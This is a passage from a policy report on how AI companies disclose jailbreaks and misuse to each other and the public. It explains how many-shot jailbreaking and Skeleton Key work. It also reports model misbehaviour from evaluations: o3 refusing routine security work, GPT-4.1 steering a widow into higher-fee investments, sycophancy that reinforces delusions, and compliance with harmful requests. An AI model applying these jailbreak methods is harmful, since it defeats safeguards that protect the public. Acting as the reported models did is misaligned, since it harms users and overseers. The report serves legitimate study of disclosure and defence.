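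| Case | Private warning to other AI developers | Indicators published | Another AI developer acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Review | None mentioned | Name of the surveillance tool | None mentioned |
| Sponsored Discontent | None mentioned | Company name, nineteen headlines | None mentioned |
| GTG-1002 | Possibly, among unnamed "industry partners" | None | None mentioned |
| Biology platform | Yes, from Anthropic to affected labs | None | None named |
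| Dating apps | Yes, from Anthropic to the other providers | Domains, network address, app files | Yes, according to Anthropic, but none named |
| Kenyan tweets | Yes, from OpenAI to Anthropic | Hashtags and a marketing persona | Yes, Anthropic |

### Why a company may hold details back

An investigator who has found one of an actor's accounts usually wants to find the rest before the actor notices, and publishing too early alerts him. A private warning to another company is less risky, but the recipient may immediately ban the actor's account on its own service, which can also alert him. Anthropic learned more about the biology platform, including how it redirected refused questions, by following its activity after the first bans. An open investigation is a good reason for delay, but a weaker one once a company has closed every account it can find and published the story, because the actor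 then already knows he has been caught.

Privacy can justify keeping some details out of a report permanently. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biology cases because the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and naming them could have put them in danger. Indicators can also identify a victim. One hacker in the September report attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, so the accounts behind his requests belonged to the customers whose keys he had stolen. Companies can reduce these risks by removing personal details, as OpenAI did with the North Korean web addresses, or by publishing only totals. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Figures for a group that large can protect individual users, but rivals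 cannot use them to find a particular hacker.

A detailed report can also show attackers how to avoid detection, and AI has shortened the time they need to react. A Russian espionage group described in the September report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite and retest it until they didn't. If a file's technical signature is published, such agents could therefore produce a new version quickly. Anthropic published indicators for this group anyway. The indicators can still help victims discover past break-ins, and the group's agents were already watching for detection.

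These reasons matter less when a company sends details privately to a few security teams. Fear of embarrassment may matter more, since the recipient could use the information to win customers. Anthropic admits some serious failures in the September report. In one surveillance case, Claude first refused to write a police report but, after the user rephrased the request, produced guidance on suppressing dissent that named ten private citizens as targets. Such admissions make the report more credible, but Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and novel, and readers cannot know what it left out.

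Publicity gives companies a reason to disclose dramatic cases and to hide embarrassing ones. In its GTG-1002 report, Anthropic argues that the abilities the hackers exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and says its own investigators used Claude extensively. A company can make that argument without releasing any addresses for others to search for.

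## Advance notice of jailbreaks that work on rivals' models

A tip about a jailbreak can help every developer whose model has the same weakness, while a tip about a hacker helps only those with whom the hacker has an account. On 2 April 2024, seven weeks after OpenAI and Microsoft announced their bans on state-linked hackers, Anthropic published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and on several competitors'. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's announcement, says Anthropic had briefed other AI developers in advance and had already added some protections to its own systems.

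### How the attack works

The attack uses the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023 this was about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. An attacker could fill that space with invented conversations in which an AI assistant answers harmful requests, then add their own request at the end. The model would still refuse after only a few such examples, but it often complied after hundreds.

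Anthropic attributes the attack's success to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without retraining. People rely on the same ability when they show a model fifty product descriptions and ask for another in the same style, so the attack may be hard to prevent without making the model worse at ordinary work.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), the paper behind the announcement, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. One test used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. In another test, on Claude 2.0 with requests on subjects such as weapons and disinformation, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The basic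 attack needed API access because chat websites such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented conversation histories.

The researchers found that the attack grew more effective in a regular way, known as a power law, as they added examples. They measured the negative logarithm of P, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. This measure is zero when the answer is certain and rises as the answer becomes less likely. With n examples in the input, its average was

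−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

Here C sets the starting level, α shows how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is the level the measure approaches as the attacker adds examples. If K is zero, every doubling of the examples cuts the measure by the same proportion. The table uses invented values (C = 12, α = 0.5, K = 0) to show the effect on the probability itself.

| Examples in the input | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
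|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 16 | 3 | 5% |
| 64 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 256 | 0.75 | 47% |

A developer who tried only four examples would see almost no harmful answers and might think the model was safe. The developer could estimate how many examples an attacker would need by measuring the probabilities and applying the law.

Anil and colleagues also trained models to respond harmlessly to such attacks. This raised C but hardly changed α. In the invented case, if C doubled to 24, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 47%. That may protect a model with a short context window, but context windows were growing. The researchers could also make the attack work with fewer examples by combining it with another jailbreak. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so attacks on them tended to need fewer.

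Warning the model worked much better. When the researchers added text before and after the user's input to caution the model about jailbreak attempts, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. This result was for Claude 2.0, on requests involving deception, with 205 examples in the input, and the researchers saw a similar pattern with shorter inputs. Another defence, which put examples of refusals before the input, reduced the success rate only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warning made the model less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't say whether the warning was among the protections it had already added to its systems.

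These figures describe models in use in early 2024, but a later model had the same problem. Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that its smallest version still became more likely to give harmful answers as the number of examples rose. Combining further training with input cleaning greatly reduced the effect while preserving normal performance. This result for one small model doesn't show how well the attack would work on the leading commercial models of 2026, some of which have separate filters as well as training. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

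### What Anthropic told its competitors

Anthropic says it confidentially shared the details of the attack with many researchers at universities and "at competing AI companies". It doesn't name the companies or say when it told them, so they may have had months to prepare or only a few days. It also doesn't say whether they received the test inputs or learned about the warning text that had worked so well on Claude.

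The recipients may have included OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, which were the obvious companies to warn because Anthropic had evidence from its tests that the attack worked on their models. Google had recently introduced a much longer context window, but Anil and colleagues left its models out of the comparison because those models didn't provide the necessary probability readings. If Anthropic briefed Google, Google probably had to run its own tests to find out how serious the problem was.

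The warning would have helped some developers more than others. OpenAI could change the filters around GPT-4 for all its customers at once, but Meta couldn't change the copies of its open-weight Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, although Llama 2's short context window limited the attack. Meta's main benefit would have been a chance to protect its next model.

Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing the attack. It had found the weakness difficult to fix and hoped that more researchers would find a solution sooner. Competitors already had the details, and Anthropic wanted developers to get used to sharing such discoveries openly. The attack was also simple, and others had studied shorter versions, so someone else would probably find it soon. Finally, Anthropic thought it was a good time to work on defences because existing models did not yet pose catastrophic risks.

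Outsiders can repeat the experiments, but their only evidence of the briefing is Anthropic's own statement. Anthropic does not name any rival that fixed its model as a result. A developer that changed its model after April 2024 could have been responding to the private notice, the published paper or its own research.

### Skeleton Key and a notice to seven companies

Microsoft says it told the affected companies about another jailbreak before publishing it in June 2024. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes how a user could persuade a model, over several messages, to add to its safety rules rather than abandon them, so that it answered harmful requests with a warning instead of refusing. In April and May, Microsoft got this to work on seven models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Readers can therefore work out who received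 the notice, which they can't do with Anthropic's notice. Microsoft had already mentioned the attack briefly in a conference talk, under the name Master Key. It added filters for models on its cloud service and updated its Copilot assistants. It doesn't say how much notice it gave the other companies or what they did with it.

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, one reported by David Kuzsmar and the other by Jacob Liddle, that each worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for its Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' notice and X only 17. The centre says that various companies sent statements and changed their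 services. However, its page contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections, and records that the other six companies sent none. Those six may have made repairs without saying so, but the page does not show whether they did.

### The dispute over publication

Publishing a jailbreak, like publishing a threat report, reaches people a private notice would probably miss, such as a start-up that has adapted an open-weight model or a hospital that runs one on its own computers. Microsoft urged customers who build their own AI systems to consider Skeleton Key and added the attack to PyRIT, its tool for testing such systems. Small developers could then check their own models, although attackers could use the same tool to look for models that were still vulnerable.

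Publication also lets researchers outside the large companies work on a fix, as the 2025 tests on Llama 3.1 show. Those tests came a year after Anthropic's announcement, so publication doesn't guarantee a quick one.

Opponents worry most about jailbreaks that nobody can fully fix, because publication gives attackers a method that may keep working. Anil and colleagues acknowledged that malicious people could easily adopt their attack and that a complete fix might be impossible. They still thought the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risks, partly because few organisations were using models in high-stakes settings such as defence and health care. They expected such use to grow quickly, so their argument for publishing was weaker by 2026.

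Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two specialists in testing AI safeguards, argued in August 2026 that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to publish until developers have fixed it (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to wait for a limited period, as in ordinary computer security, and then be free to describe their findings in general terms without publishing the full prompts.

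Developers and researchers disagree about whether companies could fix a jailbreak in that time. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a developer has seen a few examples. The many-shot results partly support both positions, since training only delayed the attack but the added warning nearly stopped it in one test.

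How much publication helps attackers also depends on what they could have found for themselves. Anthropic's attack was so simple that publishing it probably helped them little, but publishing a jailbreak that took a specialist months to develop would help them more. In that case, it makes more sense to tell affected companies privately and leave the working text out of any public account.

Non-disclosure agreements may stop researchers who report a jailbreak to one company from warning a rival whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign such agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear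 whether a participant who has reported a jailbreak to one company may also report it to another affected company.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave have a stake in better reporting channels, since they work with or lead organisations that do this kind of research, but they quote the companies' own terms in their complaint about the agreements.

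### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the findings, it imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's account doesn't say whether Amazon had warned it before the government found out.

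Anthropic says the technique allowed only routine defensive work, and that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a similar judgement from Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who said she had seen Amazon's findings. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

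The case gave companies a reason to agree on how serious a jailbreak is before they report it. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published after the model's return rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. On the last criterion, a technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted person keeps confidential gets zero. Publication can therefore only raise a jailbreak's severity on this scale. That is reasonable for deciding which flaws to fix first, but it doesn't account for the benefit to people who could protect themselves if they knew about the flaw.

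Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with looser rules than its programme for weapons jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

### Proposals for one report to every affected developer

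Even a researcher who is free to warn every developer faces a lot of paperwork, because each company has its own form and asks different questions. A company may also not accept reports of jailbreaks at all. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation*, many researchers report a flaw to just one developer or to nobody, because they lack legal protection and have no common system for passing findings on.

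In March 2025, more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed that AI companies give outsiders permission to test their models and a way to disclose what they found. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre describing existing practice as "a little bit of the Wild West". MIT News summarises a Wired article that lists three measures: a standard form for reporting flaws, support from large AI companies for people who report them, and a system for sharing flaws between providers.

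The standard form borrows from software security and collects the details a company needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* explains that researchers using the form would also follow good-faith rules, including not harming users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. If a jailbreak worked on five companies' models, the finder could describe it once and the sharing system would pass the report to all five.

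Longpre and some of the other researchers have since built a working demonstration called FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026. A user answers six required questions and any optional ones, and the software selects the developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive the report. It produces a machine-readable file that recipients can sort automatically. Users can also download a report and send it themselves, without FLARE-AI keeping a copy. This may matter to someone who has a working jailbreak and doesn't want another organisation to store it.

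*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve existing reporting systems and found that one OpenAI form had 7 fields while one from MITRE had 53. Eight of the twelve systems involved some coordination with other organisations, but recipients did not routinely pass reports on. Many AI researchers didn't know about coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center.

Companies have adopted only part of the March 2025 proposal. Staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI commented on FLARE-AI during its development, but that doesn't oblige their companies to accept its reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly when FLARE-AI was released. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can pass notices to each other, but outside researchers can't see whether they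 do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to judge how serious each jailbreak is, tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix it before the finder can publish. The organisation would also publish how long each model took to fix. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft gave such figures for other companies in 2024, and the companies might resist publishing them now, since a slow fix would give customers a reason to choose a competitor.

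## The Frontier Model Forum agreement of March 2025

The largest US developers set up their own information-sharing channel through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in March 2025, before Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for an independent organisation to pass jailbreak reports to every affected developer. Only FMF members can use the channel, and outsiders know about it almost entirely from what the FMF has chosen to publish.

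### How the agreement came about

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, in which companies promised to set up or join such a forum. The founders tasked it with identifying good safety practices, supporting research, and creating secure ways for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* list.

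To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each member company and none from outside. Going by their titles, at least four work in policy or public affairs. When the FMF reports on how well the agreement works, it is therefore reporting on the companies that govern it.

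Before the agreement, the FMF tried out briefings on findings that members had published or were about to publish. It says it helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks found by Anthropic and about OpenAI's threat reports, but it doesn't date the briefings or name the jailbreaks. If one of them was many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published on 2 April 2024, Google could have heard about it this way. Anthropic's tests had shown that the attack worked on Meta's and Mistral's models, but Anthropic would have had to warn those companies by some other route, because Meta joined the FMF seven weeks after the attack was published and Mistral has never been a member.

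Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) needed firmer rules for sharing secret details than for briefing each other on forthcoming publications, which carries little risk because the material will soon be public. The FMF spent about a year working with members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed, partly because antitrust law restricts dealings between competitors. On 28 March 2025, twenty months after its launch, the FMF announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed the agreement.

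Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. The FMF says the agreement "enables" signatories to exchange information, and none of its public descriptions mentions a duty to report. Microsoft had gone further on its own in February 2024, when it promised to notify any AI provider if a hacker it tracked was using that provider's service.

Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members are party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The phrase suggests a document separate from the membership terms. If so, a company could sign it without joining the FMF.

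### What members may share

The FMF restricts the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking. Information must also fall into one of three categories.

**Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could make a model unsafe or insecure. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training text to give the model a hidden fault. If one developer discovers planted pages on the public web, rivals that trained on the same pages need to know.

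**Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. For example, a member might send the others the domains used by a group that tried to steal its model.

**Capabilities of concern** include advanced hacking skill. Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. A developer that got such a result before releasing a model could use the agreement to tell its rivals about the model's capability. Meserole didn't say whether Anthropic did so.

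The agreement's definition of a threat covers only some kinds of misuse. On a plain reading, it excludes the Kenyan political tweets that OpenAI helped Anthropic trace and the dating apps with invented people, because neither case involved weapons, hacking or an attempt to break into a model. The platform that sent refused biology questions to a competitor's model fits better, because its operators were evading Anthropic's restrictions and some of the research might have made a virus more dangerous. Companies can still exchange warnings about scams and propaganda directly, but the FMF's agreement doesn't seem to cover them.

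In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope on practical grounds, arguing that a channel with a vague purpose tends to flood some people with trivial information and miss others who urgently need it. A limited set of subjects also makes it easier to bring together the staff who work on each problem. But a sender has to decide whether a case qualifies, often before it knows much. An investigator who has just found a suspicious account may not be able to tell whether its owner is a student, a petty thief or part of a state hacking group.

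### What a recipient may do with a warning

The May 2026 brief also lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all of them limited to safety and security.

| Permitted use | For example |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Searching for a hacking group's known domains |
| Safe development of models | Generating training examples that teach a model to resist a known attack |
| Incident response | Planning in advance how to contain a particular kind of attack |
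| Model evaluations | Adding the attack to a set of safety tests |
| Safeguards | Improving a filter so that it blocks the attack |
| Safety research | Studying why the attack works |
| Safety guidance | Changing internal safety rules |
| Monitoring and detection | Looking for unusual behaviour that suggests misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing the same flaw in the company's own systems |

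An invented example shows how these rules would work. Developer A's testers find a way to word questions about a dangerous virus that gets A's model to answer in 34 of 50 attempts.

1. A decides that the finding counts as a vulnerability and concerns a biological risk, so it may share it. A sends developer B the exact wording and a short explanation.
2. B tries the wording on its own model, which answers in 20 of 50 attempts.
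3. B writes 500 variations, trains its model to refuse them and adjusts its filter.
4. B repeats the test, and the model now answers once in 50 attempts.
5. B adds the jailbreak to the tests it runs on every new model. It also searches its records for users who have already tried it.

Each of B's steps matches at least one permitted use. B may not tell a hospital choosing between the two companies that A's model failed 34 times out of 50, or use A's material to make its own model better at virology for paying customers. If the report also reveals that A was testing an unreleased model, B may not bring forward its own launch in response, since that has nothing to do with safety.

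The ban on using the report for launch plans would be very hard to enforce. An executive who has read A's report can't forget it, and nobody outside B could prove why the launch date changed. A is better protected if B's safety team doesn't share the report with the rest of the company. The FMF says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions to these risks, but it doesn't say whether they may pass what they learn to product planners.

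Even imperfect limits can make a company more willing to send a warning. In the earlier hypothetical example of two developers, rules that cut the sender's expected loss from 2 points to 1 would lower the patience threshold from 2/3 to 1/3.

The list leaves some questions open. Training a model to resist a jailbreak may also help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which customers would like. Safety research is a permitted use, but the FMF doesn't say whether B could publish a paper about A's jailbreak without A's consent. It also doesn't say whether B could warn a university that runs B's open-weight model on its own computers. The answers may be in the agreement itself, which the FMF has not published.

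### How members sort what they find

Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a set of guidelines on who should receive the results of biological safety tests. These tests measure how much a model could help someone cause biological harm. The guidelines reflect early thinking among the Forum's members and don't bind them, but they are the most detailed public account of how members divide information between the public, each other and a smaller group.

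| Tier | Who may receive it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general method, the main results, the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers | A full description of the feared attack, detailed methods and analysis |
| Private | Those who need the information to act, such as the model's developer or a national security agency | Specific model vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

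Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps biology students solve problems in a virus experiment. It could publish the type of trial it ran, the students' level of training and the overall level of risk. It would tell only trusted contacts exactly how an attacker might use such help. If one student found wording that got past the model's safeguards, the developer would keep it private.

Test results can move information into a more restricted tier. For example, developers should normally say which models they tested, but not if the test reveals a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may publish little more than an overall risk rating. Some of the experts the FMF consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

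This caution is reasonable given the danger, but it means the public may learn least about the most alarming results. It also lets the developer, which has a product to sell, largely decide how much to publish.

The private tier is hard to reconcile with the agreement. The guidelines say that specific vulnerabilities should not be shared with trusted networks, which include other AI developers, but the agreement allows members to share jailbreaks. The two are compatible if the jailbreak also works on the recipient's model, because the recipient then needs the details to protect its own users. The recipient doesn't need them for that purpose if the jailbreak works only on the sender's model.

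In that case, the guidelines would keep the jailbreak private until the developer has fixed it or a set period has passed. They give 12 months as an example, about four times the usual 90 days for software flaws. During that time, a developer could tell trusted contacts that a model can be exploited, but not which model or how. Such a warning would be of little use to recipients beyond prompting them to test their own models.

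### What members shared in the first year

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first reported the results on 16 February 2026. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols.

A jailbreak repository is a collection of known jailbreaks. A developer can run them against a new model before release to see which still work, so the collection stays useful long after the jailbreaks are first reported. It is also more dangerous than a single report, because anyone who stole it would have many attacks to try. The FMF doesn't say how large the repositories are, who contributed to them or what the safety protocols contain.

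Members also used the agreement to work on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a good or bad purpose. For example, a hospital engineer or someone planning an attack might ask how long a virus survives in the air. Answering may help the attacker, but a model that refuses is less useful to the engineer. The FMF says members developed sets of test questions and guidance on how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

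Besides warning each other about particular flaws, the companies are working out together which requests their models should refuse. A shared standard could have prevented some of the switching seen on the biology platform, because users gain less by moving between models that refuse roughly the same requests. But if the standard is wrong, every member's model could refuse the same legitimate requests from scientists.

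The FMF said it would release more about this material later in 2026. As of 10 September, its list of publications included new papers on AI agents and on safety tests in several languages, but no title on dual-use prompts.

### Companies outside the agreement

In February 2026 the FMF also said it intended to test sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand", and in June Meserole listed the same six members. The FMF's September publications list includes no announcement of a new member or signatory. No company has publicly joined a trial, though one may have done so privately.

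The gap matters because jailbreaks often work on models from companies outside the group. When the CERT Coordination Center reported two jailbreaks in 2025, it notified seven companies. A message through the FMF would have reached Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Mistral or X.

Existing members have reasons to be careful about whom they admit. A new signatory might receive a large collection of jailbreaks on its first day and have little to offer in return for months. Each extra company also adds people who could leak the material. Chinese developers face a further obstacle, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to invite companies they suspect of copying their models. The three have used the FMF to exchange information about Chinese companies they suspect of this, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying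 in China*.

### How far outsiders can check the results

In May 2026 the FMF said that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Three months earlier it had said only that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve. It published no case between the two statements to explain the stronger wording. It has not said which model became safer, which attack stopped working or how long a repair took.

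Meserole testified to the subcommittee that the FMF had successfully established its sharing mechanism. He described no attack that it had helped to stop, even though the hearing was about AI and cybersecurity.

Neither the text of the agreement nor the number of exchanges is public. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's web page on the programme, lists the announcement, the February update and the May brief. None of these contains the text or a count, or specifies which members send information, whether some only receive it, or what happens to a company that breaks the rules on use. The annual report covers the programme in one page without figures, but includes detailed figures for the research fund the FMF now manages, such as the more than $5.2 million awarded to 11 recipients in November 2025.

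The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that it was exchanging information on model copying through the FMF, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. This evidence from outside the FMF suggests that the agreement has probably led to some sharing, but it doesn't show that any model became safer. Companies also have a stronger reason to cooperate on model copying than on most jailbreaks, because copying directly threatens their profits.

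Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange information about child sexual abuse online, shows how much a similar scheme can publish. The Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs Lantern, says in its *Lantern transparency report 2025* that the programme had 31 companies by the end of 2025, which shared 983,602 signals that year, mostly web addresses and hashes (digital fingerprints of files). It counts at least 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content that recipients acted against, on top of what the senders had already dealt with. It also describes individual cases, including one in which information from Meta led the payments company Block to close 18 accounts connected to suspected sales of abuse material. The report also names eight companies that had enrolled but did not yet contribute regularly. The figures on results are incomplete, since reporting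 them is voluntary and only 26 companies did so. The *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* counted action against 102,082 accounts, so the 2025 figure was about 69% lower. The Tech Coalition warns that changes in how companies track results affect such comparisons, but readers can see the drop and ask about it.

The FMF would find it harder to produce such figures. A web address either leads to abuse material or doesn't, whereas a jailbreak may work half the time on one model and hardly ever on another. One report about a biological weapon could also matter more than a thousand about minor flaws, so a total would be a poor measure of the exchange's value. But Meta and Microsoft belong to both schemes, and the Lantern report names both companies in its case studies, so they have evidently accepted some publicity about what they share through Lantern.

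BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that publishing details about the programme could help criminals evade it, expose companies to legal scrutiny and attract governments that want users' data. It suggested publishing some information and showing the rest only to selected outsiders. The FMF could do the same. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a yearly total of reported jailbreaks or the typical time members took to fix them. Monthly figures would be riskier because, with only six members, a report of a dangerous capability in August might reveal that one of them was about to release a powerful model.

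Case descriptions could leave out names. For example, the FMF might say that one member reported a jailbreak that also worked on three other members' models, and that all three blocked it within 30 days. To support the claim of improvement, the FMF would also have to say whether the recipients already knew about the flaw. Lantern plans to record cases in which a company had acted before a signal arrived, so that it can separate new discoveries from confirmations.

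The FMF would also like companies to use voluntary channels for near misses and other lesser incidents, rather than file formal reports with the authorities. It argues that companies limit what they tell each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. That is plausible, but officials might never hear about these events unless the FMF agrees terms for sharing with governments, which it says it is exploring.

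In June 2026, Amazon discovered a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which seems to be the kind of case the agreement was designed for. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed it, and the jailbreak could help with hacking. Yet no warning through the channel appears in Anthropic's account or the FMF's publications. Amazon may have sent one privately. If it didn't, nothing in the FMF's public descriptions suggests that it broke the agreement.

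## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, about three months after the Frontier Model Forum announced its sharing agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI in its own report (OpenAI, 2025) and Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

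### How the exercise worked

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the connection that customers' software uses. All the models were already on sale. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

Both companies switched off or loosened some of the filters around their models. A filter can block a dangerous question before the model receives it, in which case the tester learns nothing about the model itself. The results therefore describe models with less protection than usual, and a ChatGPT user might have been refused where Anthropic's testers got an answer.

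| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with harmful requests, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Main method | Long conversations led by an AI auditor | Prepared sets of prompts and 13 simulated tasks |
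| Rival's private reasoning | Not available | Available, and quoted in the report |

The last row matters for o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models because they can reason in writing before they answer. Anthropic had to leave out any test that required reading this reasoning.

In Anthropic's largest test, the auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse. Researchers gave it 250 short scenarios. It turned them into simulated situations, played the user, and wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model). Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was judging, and the researchers reviewed some of the material. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

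### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse, often complying with clearly harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged them to. The testers saw models help simulated users shop for nuclear materials, plan attacks on sporting events and develop spyware. Some requests took several attempts or a weak excuse such as research, but Bowman and colleagues say a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. The scores depended heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose, so no percentage for these results would be meaningful.

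In one conversation, GPT-4.1 acted as an investment adviser to a retired widow who worried about volatile markets. To raise the firm's fees, it proposed putting 85% of her money into shares and riskier alternatives. Claude wrote in a summary that fees would rise by more than 3 percentage points, from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%, but those figures give a rise of only 1.6 to 2.2 points. In the transcript, GPT-4.1 reached 3 points by also counting other charges. The advice was bad either way, but the error is a reason to be careful with a method that relies on AI-written summaries of thousands of conversations.

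The researchers also looked for refusals of harmless requests and found few. o3 had the highest rate, at about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one case, o3 repeatedly refused routine security work, including reviewing a document.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily. In the worst conversations, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the beliefs after a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3 advised a simulated cancer patient on gathering evidence against a doctor she accused of poisoning her, and never questioned her story as it grew to include several murders and organised crime.

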